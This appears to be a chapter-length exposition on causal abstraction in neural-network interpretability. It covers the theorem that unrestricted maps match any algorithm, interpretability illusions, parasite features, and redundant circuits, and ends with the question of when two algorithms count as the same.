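DAS looks only for rotations, but the definition of abstraction-under-translation allows any reversible re-description of a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that once any such re-description is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions, and that the match holds under every interchange intervention.

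### The theorem

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give it, without a tie.
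4. The network is big enough. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a unit to itself, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Given these assumptions, there is an alignment map under which the algorithm has an IIA of 100%. This result covers swaps of several variables at once, and swaps whose source run was already altered by an earlier swap. It doesn't cover forcing a variable to a value that no such run produces.

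### How the proof works

We can carry out the proof by hand on the earlier network with two units, u₁ and u₂, which copy the inputs x₁ and x₂. Suppose the network adds their values and answers yes if the total is above 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Another algorithm gets the same answers by checking whether the inputs are equal, storing the result as V, and answering yes if V is true and x₁ is 1. The network never compares its inputs, so the algorithm looks like a poor description of the network.

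The map replaces u₁ and u₂ with new coordinates, p and q. It numbers the four inputs and gives each one its number twice:

| Input | u₁, u₂ | p, q | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | true |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | false |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | false |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | true |

We assign p to V, so a p of 1 or 4 means that the inputs are equal. The other coordinate, q, does not belong to any variable and keeps its base value during a swap.

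If the base is 1, 0 and the source is 0, 0, copying p from the source gives p = 1 and q = 3. No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm combines V = true with x₁ = 1 and answers yes, so we let the combination stand for u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 2. Their total of 4 makes the network answer yes as well. If the base is 1, 1 and the source is 0, 1, the swap gives p = 2 and q = 4. The algorithm answers no, so we choose activations with a low total, such as −1 and −1.

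The algorithm outputs yes for three of these twelve mixed combinations and no for the other nine. We choose different activations for each combination, and all the swaps succeed. The rest of the map can be anything that keeps the whole map reversible.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. Assumption 2 lets the map give every input a distinct value on every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, the coordinates show which inputs the base and source came from, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. Assumption 3 guarantees that some activations produce that answer. A tiny change in those activations leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a whole region of activations. The region contains too many points to list, whereas assumption 1 ensures that we can list the swaps, so we never run out of activations.

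Whoever builds the map has already worked out every answer, much as we supplied the labels for Putnam's rock. But Putnam's labels matched only one history, while this match also holds when we intervene on separate variables. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem "an even stronger triviality argument". The theorem gets around Chalmers's requirement of separate regions in the way he feared, because the coordinates p and q each depend on both units and are separate only in our description.

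### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies Assumption 2, which may seem the least plausible assumption because we might expect a network to discard details it doesn't need. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, different prompts still lead to different activations at the last word-piece after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models without finding two prompts that gave the same activations. Their method can recover the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying possible word-pieces at each position until one fits.

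Nikolaou and colleagues note that two prompts can still produce the same internal state if someone rounds the network's numbers coarsely or gives two word-pieces identical starting vectors. Their proof also requires each unit to apply a smooth function, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

The small ReLU network that compared two pairs of objects shows what happens when a layer does lose information. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set every unit in its first layer to zero. An algorithm that stores the first object until the last step treats these inputs differently. If the base is 0, 0, 0, 0, copying the first object from 0, 0, 0, 0 leaves the pairs alike, but copying it from 1, 1, 0, 0 makes them unlike. The network's activations are the same for both sources, so no map can give both answers. The later layer can't recover the lost information, so this network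 can't match that algorithm, however complicated the map is.

Trained networks seem to lose information less often. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on a version of this task in which each object is a list of four numbers. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs that produced the same activations. The network had kept the details of individual objects, but some of the differences were tiny. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for inputs whose comparisons differed.

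The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, while a computer stores them with limited precision. This probably matters little for an experiment, because sixteen 32-bit numbers have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible combinations, which leaves plenty of spare activations for any set of swaps researchers could test.

### Finding the maps in practice

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on the task with two pairs of objects. The simplest left the activations unchanged, and the researchers searched for suitable groups of units. The next was a rotation, as in DAS. The most flexible was a reversible network. Each layer splits the activations into halves, a and b, adds a function of b to a, and then adds a function of the new a to b. The functions can be complicated, but subtracting them in reverse order always undoes the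 step. The main experiments used ten of these layers.

They tested the same three algorithms as Geiger and colleagues did in their DAS experiments, and scored each map on inputs that weren't used to train it. With rotations, the IIA again fell sharply in the third layer, both for the algorithm with two comparisons and for the one with only the left comparison. With reversible networks, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer for both algorithms. The drop that had seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons therefore appeared only with the less flexible maps.

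The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50%, which is chance, with all three kinds of map. This doesn't contradict the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on its training examples. They conclude that the network was too small for the complicated function the proof requires, and that the faint differences between similar inputs probably made the job harder.

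They also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. The first algorithm checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", then answers yes if either check succeeds. The second checks "middle" and "first or last", then requires both. The two algorithms always give the same answer. They trained one network so that swaps in its second layer behaved as the first algorithm predicts. In that layer, IIA with rotations was perfect for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. With reversible networks, it was nearly perfect for both. The result was similar when they trained a network to use the second algorithm.

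This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the theorem is. The maps were small enough to train and worked on new inputs, but the researchers couldn't use them to distinguish the algorithm they had built in from one they hadn't.

### Networks that can't do the task

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found good matches for networks that don't. In an untrained network with random weights, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with two comparisons.

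The results were more extreme for language models. The researchers used a task called indirect object identification, in which a model continues a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found a mango, and Bob gave it to", where the right answer is Ann. The proposed algorithm's single variable records whether the person giving is the first or second one named. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The researchers tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but with reversible networks the untrained versions of all four reached a nearly perfect IIA.

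An exact match is impossible for a network that fails the task, because the network and the algorithm already disagree when nobody intervenes. The IIA can still be high because it mostly scores runs in which someone has swapped in a value from a different input. If we raise the threshold in our two-unit network from 1.5 to 5, the network answers no to every input, so it gets 1, 1 wrong. But we can still choose activations that make its answer match the algorithm's for all twelve mixed combinations. The other four swaps use the same input as base and source, so they change nothing, and only the one with 1, 1 fails. The IIA is therefore 15 out of 16, or 94%.

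In such a case, the map is doing the task. Researchers can catch this by reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside the IIA, and by including swaps that copy a run's value into itself. These checks help only when the network fails the task. They wouldn't have exposed the rival algorithm in the experiment with three pairs, because those networks answered almost every question correctly.

### Is the definition empty?

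Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction "becomes vacuous without assumptions about how models encode information". They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but allowing every map lets us match a network to any algorithm. We therefore have to trade the accuracy of a match against the complexity of the map, and they see no principled way to do so.

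They trained networks on the task with three pairs without steering them towards either algorithm. A reversible network with one layer could match these trained networks to the "first and middle" algorithm almost perfectly, but it never fully matched their second layer to the other algorithm, however wide it was. A reversible network with ten layers could match them to both almost perfectly. The result with one layer suggests that the trained networks use only the "first and middle" algorithm, the result with ten layers suggests that they use both, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either result.

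Researchers debated a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to calculate the variable itself, so we may learn little about the network from the probe's success. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity but never settled the question, according to Sutter and colleagues.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are instead inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem matches it to. In their view, a causal explanation should let us work out how to control a system and what would have happened if things had been different. The map lets us do this for every question we can answer using the algorithm, and lets us change one variable without disturbing the others. They add that an implementation claim can be true without explaining much.

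A good explanation, they argue, should also help us predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. In their example, a child can judge whether two pairs match when one pair contains shapes and the other contains faces. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. An artificial mapping between the child's brain and the algorithm would give us no reason to expect this.

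This position is consistent, but it makes "implements" a very weak word. In our two-unit example, we controlled the network by working out the algorithm's answer and then choosing activations that produced it. We could do the same with any device that can give both answers and doesn't lose its input. If a claim of implementation is true of every such device, it can't help us decide how a particular one works. Sutter and colleagues are right that the unrestricted definition can't help with this, and Geiger, Harding and Icard don't really deny it. The two groups disagree about whether to fix the problem by changing the definition of implementation or the standards for a good explanation.

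### Could anyone learn the maps?

The two groups also describe the experiments differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that the operations the theorem guarantees "could not even be learned" with reversible networks of many layers. If this were true of every algorithm tested, it would support their view that trivial matches exist only in principle, but it is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other algorithms, Sutter and colleagues learned maps that worked on new inputs, including some for untrained networks and for a rival of the algorithm they had built in.

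Sutter and colleagues' results don't show that every match can be found in practice, either. The theorem covers all algorithms, but they tried only a handful, and for one of those, every map they trained on a large set of examples failed. A larger reversible network might have succeeded.

A failed search is also weak evidence that no match can be found. When the researchers trained a map for the smallest untrained Pythia model, progress stalled between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps before the error suddenly dropped. If they had stopped at 5,000 steps, they would have reported a failure. They also repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. For one version that had learned the task, they never found a good map, which they attribute to how they trained the map rather than to the model.

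### What counts as a new input?

The best evidence for requiring prediction comes from Sutter and colleagues' own experiments. In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When the researchers tested the maps on new names, they could no longer find a match for the untrained model, whose maps had apparently relied on particular names. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave a perfect IIA, and a rotation did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

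But new inputs alone aren't enough. The maps that matched the rival algorithm with three pairs also succeeded on new inputs drawn at random in the same way as the training inputs. The test with new names was harder because its inputs differed from the training inputs in a respect the map could have exploited. Sutter and colleagues report no comparable test for the networks whose algorithm they knew, so we don't know whether one would have ruled out the rival algorithm.

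Ordinary behaviour can't reveal it either, because both algorithms for the three-pair task give the same answer to every possible input. Their predictions differ only when we intervene or when part of the process breaks. To choose between them, we have to keep the map fixed and test whether swaps still succeed on new kinds of input. Ordinary answers are more useful when the candidate algorithms have different limits. For instance, an algorithm that adds at most 1,000 odd numbers and one that multiplies make different predictions for 2,000.

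### What the theorem means for two runs

Suppose a network meets the theorem's assumptions and squares numbers by multiplying on some runs and adding odd numbers on others. We propose that it always adds the odd numbers from the largest down. When squaring 5, this method reaches a total of 9 + 7 = 16 after two additions. If we copy that total into a run on 4, the method predicts 16 + 3 + 1 = 20. The theorem guarantees a map that sends the mixed coordinates to activations from which the rest of the network outputs 20, even if the network was multiplying in the run on 4.

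One fixed map does this for every run, so requiring the same map for both runs isn't enough. A perfect IIA under an unrestricted map is no evidence that two runs share their reasoning, because we could equally well have matched both to multiplication. We also couldn't use such maps to show that the runs differ, since every proposed algorithm for the task would fit both.

The theorem doesn't imply that all runs of a network use the same mechanism, and it doesn't affect interventions that don't require a map. For example, overwriting the squaring program's memory cell still changes the answer when a run adds but not when it multiplies, whatever coordinates we use to describe the program.

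When a claim about shared reasoning does depend on a map, researchers should decide which maps to allow before they see which algorithm fits, and they need to report that choice and the reason for it. Most allow only linear maps, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* does when it uses DAS. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires maps that can treat each combination of activations separately. But *Parasite Features* proves that linear maps, and under stricter conditions even rotations, can also produce false matches.

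## Do simpler maps single out the algorithm a network uses?

The theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't apply to linear maps, which mix a network's activations in fixed proportions. But a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses or find one that the network doesn't use.

### Why most researchers use linear maps

One argument for linear maps is that a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can recover any quantity that the previous layer stores along a single direction, however many units that direction involves. In the earlier model with tilted axes, for example, a later unit could recover x₁ by computing 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂. A quantity stored in a more complicated way takes more units to recover, so we might expect training to favour storing quantities along single directions.

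The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store their variables along directions, or in flat spaces of a few dimensions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite a large body of experiments in its favour in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Single units often play several roles at once, so a method that examines them one by one would miss much of what a network stores.

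Some networks don't fit the hypothesis. *Parasite Features* cites Csordás and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks use non-linear representations to store sequences, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models use trigonometry to add. A linear map could miss a variable stored this way. Suppose a single unit stores two digits as one number, such as 37 for 3 and 7. Later layers could separate the digits by rounding, but a linear map of one number can only rescale it, so no swap can replace the 3 and keep the 7.

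So a failed search with linear maps is weak evidence that a variable is missing. Researchers also disagree about how much a successful search proves.

### An unused unit and a silent one

Swapping a value between runs changes the output only if the value differs between the two runs and the later layers respond to the change. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts of a network. Their simplest example has three units and outputs whatever number x it receives:

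| Unit | Value when the input is x | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | x | 0 |
| H₂ | 0 | 2 |
| H₃ | x | 1 |

The output is 2H₂ + H₃. H₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. H₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0, so the output always equals H₃.

Suppose we rotate the axes so that H₁ + H₂ is one coordinate and H₁ − H₂ is another, and replace only the base run's sum with the source run's. If the base input is 1, then H₁, H₂ and H₃ are 1, 0 and 1. If the source input is 5, its sum is 5. Setting the base run's sum to 5 and keeping its difference at 1 makes H₁ 3 and H₂ 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had transferred the input, although H₃ hasn't changed.

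Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The swap uses the variation in H₁ to switch on H₂, much as changing one of Olympia's troughs could start the idle copies of the original computer.

They found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on indirect object identification, the earlier task with Ann and Bob. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer, one of the blocks of units between a transformer's attention heads. The direction seemed to record the order of the names, although an earlier analysis had concluded that the layer played almost no part in the task. They expect such directions to be common, because many directions in an MLP layer's hidden units have no effect on the layer's output. They also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that they considered genuine, and supported this with experiments on the components that write to it and read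 from it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that there is any illusion. In their view, the small network can also be seen as computing x − x + x. To check this, we can write s for H₁ + H₂ and d for H₁ − H₂. Since 2H₂ equals s − d, the output is s − d + H₃, and all three terms equal x on an ordinary run. The swap changed s but not d or H₃, so it showed something real about how the network responds.

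The algebra is right, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they find it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. Their description seems better for explaining an ordinary run, because deleting H₁ and H₂ leaves every ordinary output the same, while deleting H₃ makes every output 0.

The two groups also disagree about how to detect an illusion. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next step and a part that does, then repeat the swap using only the second part. If the effect shrinks a lot, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to H₃, which both groups consider genuine. The part of H₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore mark H₃ as a suspected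 illusion, even though it is the only unit that carries the number.

This objection depends on whether the remaining part is stretched back to full length. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov's code does this and that it makes the problem worse. In this network it removes the problem, because a swap along the full-length direction sets the units to 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because the output depends on only one direction and stretching turns every candidate into the same one. With or without stretching, the test can't separate the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network.

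A more direct check does separate them. If we hold H₂ at 0, its value on every ordinary run, swapping the sum no longer affects the output, but swapping H₃ still does. The check is harder in a large network, because we would have to find which directions normally stay at 0.

Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 result, which is that the IIA in the disputed MLP layers was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far a swap moved the model's preference from one name towards the other, and that preference can move a long way without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with about 85% in their own work on Alpaca. Anyone who required a high IIA would not have been misled by those layers, but a false variable might also be able to reach a high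 IIA.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes how this can happen with two directions in a layer. Activations along a discriminative direction separate the inputs into two groups, such as sentences about men and sentences about women. Pushing the activations along a steering direction changes the output, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. A parasite feature is a false variable that a map creates by joining the two directions, although the network doesn't use the discriminative direction to set the steering direction.

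We can work through an example with two units, g and n. The unit g is −1 if the sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and nothing reads it. The unit n sets the verb: "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now we re-describe the layer with the coordinates g and g − n, and swap the first coordinate from the woman's run into the man's:

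| Run | g, n | First and second coordinates | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (base) | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | is |
| Woman (source) | 1, −1 | 1, 2 | is |
| Man after the swap | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | are |

The second coordinate, g − n, has to stay at 0, so raising g to 1 also raises n to 1. As a result, g seems to control the verb, even though nothing in the network uses it.

The map reproduces this change in only one direction. If we swap the man's first coordinate into the woman's run, the coordinates are −1 and 2, so g is −1, n is −3, and the verb stays singular. Without a swap, the network does not follow the rule "plural verbs for women" either, since it gives the woman "is".

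The paper proves that a linear map can do this in any network with suitable directions. The map measures the difference between two runs along the discriminative direction and adds a multiple of it along the steering direction. The multiple has to be large enough to change the output when the inputs belong to different groups, but small enough to leave it unchanged when they belong to the same group.

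For example, suppose g lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men, n lies between −1.2 and −0.8, and the verb is reliably plural when n is above 0.5 and reliably singular when n is below −0.5. A man and a woman differ by at least 1.8 in g, and n may have to rise by 1.7, from −1.2 to 0.5, so the multiple must be more than about 0.94. Two women differ by at most 0.2 in g, and n may be able to rise by only 0.3, from −0.8 to −0.5, before the verb stops being reliably singular, so the multiple must be less than 1.5. Any value between these limits works, including the 1 we used above.

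For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output doesn't change. An exact match therefore also requires the network to give the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary runs. This is roughly true when a language model adds two-digit numbers, but not for the rule about women and plural verbs.

With a rotation, we can't choose the multiple freely, so the problem is less likely. If we turn the axes in our example by 45 degrees and swap g + n, n rises only from −1 to 0, which is borderline. But if g were −3 for men and 3 for women, the same swap would raise n to 2. The paper proves that even a rotation can create a parasite feature if the unused signal is strong enough compared with the steering signal.

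The researchers then looked for parasite features in trained language models. They added a small step to DAS that stretches two of the rotated coordinates, which adds only three adjustable numbers to the map. They trained this map on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. There is no reason to expect the model to use such a rule, but the swaps had strong effects on new sentences across many layers. Rotations alone were less effective. In GPT-2 Medium, however, a rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, so using only rotations does not reliably prevent parasite features.

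### A carry that may not be one

That parasite feature wouldn't mislead anyone, because nobody would propose that a language model chooses verbs by gender. The paper's other experiment concerns a feature that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried digit in addition. DAS had reached an IIA of only 65% for this feature in Llama-3.1, although the model answers more than 99% of two-digit sums correctly.

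With the extra step, the swaps worked well. Changing the supposed carry moved the answer by 10, as it should. This looks like evidence that Llama stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

But the researchers also used the same distinction between sums to train the map to change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6%. Nothing in schoolbook addition would make a carry change an answer by 7, so they concluded that the map was flexible enough to connect the carry to almost any change. The version with 10 could still be true, but the swaps would probably have succeeded whether or not Llama used the carry in this way, so their success is weak evidence that it did.

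They also moved activations to many points in the plane the map had found. The groups of inputs separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up, with singular subjects already in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

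Finally, they removed the plane from the layer by setting the activations along it to zero. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed ten random planes instead, the average was 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the map's plane may do slightly more than a random one. But 45% of sums of random two-digit numbers need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the plane held the model's only record of the carry.

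Together these results are good evidence that the carry found by the map is parasitic. They don't show that Llama has no carry, because it might represent one non-linearly or in several places. The paper also points out that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the plane.

A deeper difficulty is that the definition counts a match as parasitic only if the two directions are causally independent in the network, which the paper acknowledges is hard to define. It suggests two signs of independence: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one doesn't affect the model's response to the other. We can be confident that gender and verb number are unrelated because we know English grammar, but in the addition case we were trying to find out whether the carry controls the tens digit.

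### Several explanations for one small network

Besides false matches such as parasite features, a network can have several matches with no obvious flaw. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible explanation of certain kinds.

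They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network's units and connections that produce a given behaviour. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with its activations.

They then started with two algorithms and looked for each in the network. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 perfect ways to match their variables to parts of the network.

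These matches used groups of units, without rotation. So even if we allow only the simplest maps, more than one algorithm may still fit.

The large counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A working circuit will often still work with a spare unit added, and then it counts twice. XOR is also easy to match because it has only four basic inputs, though the researchers report that the number of explanations grew with network size. More importantly, two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly.

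A later paper from the same group, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), reduces the problem to a network we can check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a circuit, we set every unit outside it to zero:

| Circuit | Y when X is 0 | Y when X is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
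| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

The last three circuits all match the full network. Preferring the smallest rules out the only circuit that describes the whole network and leaves two, one with only A and one with only B. The units are interchangeable, so there is no impartial way to choose between these two.

Intervening on A and B shows which circuit the network uses. Suppose X is 0 and we force A to 1. The full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0, which rules it out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit with both.

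### Subsets of neurons in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar redundancy in language models that people use. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the test. A model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons (single units in MLP layers). This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons do.

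Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then ranked the first step's answer above the right one in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

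Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the model's preference in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Among the questions where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so on 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Yavuz found that the neurons' effects mostly add up, so the separate subsets don't show that the models had two separate mechanisms for those questions. If each of several neurons pushes the answer a little way and the total only has to cross a threshold, many different combinations can produce the answer, just as different groups of voters can each supply a majority. The results on confidence fit this explanation: separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but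 in 4 of the 13 where its preference was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, and describes the study as pilot-scale.

The experiment does show that "these neurons changed the answer" is a weak claim about reasoning, because other sets of changes may also be sufficient to change it. Yavuz didn't try to trace how the neurons connect to the rest of the model, so the subsets are not complete circuits.

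### How far the proposed checks help

One proposed way to narrow down the candidates is to prefer simpler explanations. This rules out maps that list the answers, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for cases where many explanations fit because the data don't constrain them enough. But it failed in the network with two copies of X, and it does little against parasite features, since three extra numbers made the difference in Llama. A penalty strict enough to exclude those three numbers would also exclude many of the non-linear variables that networks seem to use.

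Another check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. The "dead salmon" in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. In the paper's similar example with BERT, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance using any layer of the trained model. But its accuracy at each layer was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes were apparently relying on information already present in the words.

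This control takes little compute. With 20 random networks, a result that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 5%. The control would have exposed the good matches that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained networks. But it tests only whether training made a difference. A parasite feature would still pass if it depended on a steering direction that the network learned in training, such as the one for verb number, because the untrained networks would fail.

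Ablation, removing part of a network and checking what breaks, tests more directly whether the network needs that part. The result depends on what replaces it. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B while it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect, because they were nearly the same every time. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

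Ablation can also miss parts that the network uses. In the network with two copies of X, deleting either A or B leaves every answer right because the other takes over. Testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Richer interventions solve that problem, since forcing A to 1 when X is 0 shows that A can set the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats them as the main remedy for networks with several sufficient pathways. It also acknowledges that we may not know which interventions will separate the pathways if they depend on the input, and that a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out a high IIA for another.

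Richer interventions also take the network further from its ordinary states. A and B are always equal on ordinary runs, so forcing A to 1 while B is 0 creates a combination that never occurs naturally. We can't ban all such combinations, because this one gave us the right answer. A milder rule would allow each unit only the values it takes on some ordinary run. This rule permits the test of A and excludes the swap that raised H₂ to 2, but it doesn't exclude our parasite feature, because n is positive whenever the subject is plural.

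Ablation can therefore make a part that the network uses look unused, if another part can replace it. Interventions that swap through a map tend to produce the opposite error, where an unused part looks used. In our two-unit example, we can check for this by changing g directly, without the map. The verb stays the same, so the apparent effect came from n. In a language model, g and n might each be spread over thousands of units, and we would have to find both directions before we could change one without the other.

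## When do two networks count as using one algorithm?

The two runs of the squaring program followed the same procedure when described roughly, but different procedures when described in more detail. The same problem arises when we compare two networks, even if we know every step they take.

### Euclid's method and the choice of level

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. The usual version uses division. For 21 and 6, we divide 21 by 6, which leaves a remainder of 3, then divide 6 by 3, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 21 and 6 become 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, and finally 3 and 3.

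The subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's algorithm match if finding a remainder counts as one step, but not if each subtraction does. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who can't yet divide could use it, but most mathematicians would call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

More detail doesn't always reveal more differences. Suppose we program both versions for a very simple machine that writes each number as a row of strokes. The natural way to divide on this machine is to subtract repeatedly, so the two programs may turn out identical.

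Blass and colleagues argue that no precise rule could sort all programs into groups that each express one algorithm. One reason is that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on our purpose. Suppose program P needs the output of program Q as its input. We can run Q once and store its output, which is fast but may take a lot of memory. Or we can run Q again whenever P needs another character, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone who is short of memory should treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory could call the difference a detail.

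Another reason is that small differences add up. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one entry, the pivot, separating the smaller entries from the larger ones, and sorting each part the same way. Some versions use the middle value of three entries as the first pivot. Using five entries instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does any further small increase. But if we continue until we use the whole list, finding the pivot is almost as hard as sorting, and the result does seem to be a new algorithm. A rule that divides programs into groups must be transitive: if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Our judgments about quicksort don't meet this requirement, so they can't supply such a rule.

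These arguments rule out a single definition for all purposes, but a definition can still be precise for one purpose. For example, *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of how programs run. We still have to decide what a trace should record. If it records every subtraction, the two versions of Euclid's algorithm count as different algorithms.

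In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a way to fix the level at which to compare algorithms. In his terms, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also carry out the same algorithm, described in terms of each system's basic operations. On a machine with built-in division, the two versions of Euclid's method are different algorithms. On a machine that can only subtract, each division becomes a series of subtractions, and the difference may disappear. Pylyshyn wanted to compare computer models with people, whose basic operations psychologists have to infer from evidence such as reaction times.

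We know a neural network's basic operations, such as multiplying by weights and adding. But at that level, almost any two separately trained networks differ. We could treat something larger as basic, such as comparing two objects, but then we are again choosing the level ourselves.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have argued about this choice for networks that do modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. A 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12, and reported that the networks had learned different algorithms.

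In both algorithms, the network places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees.

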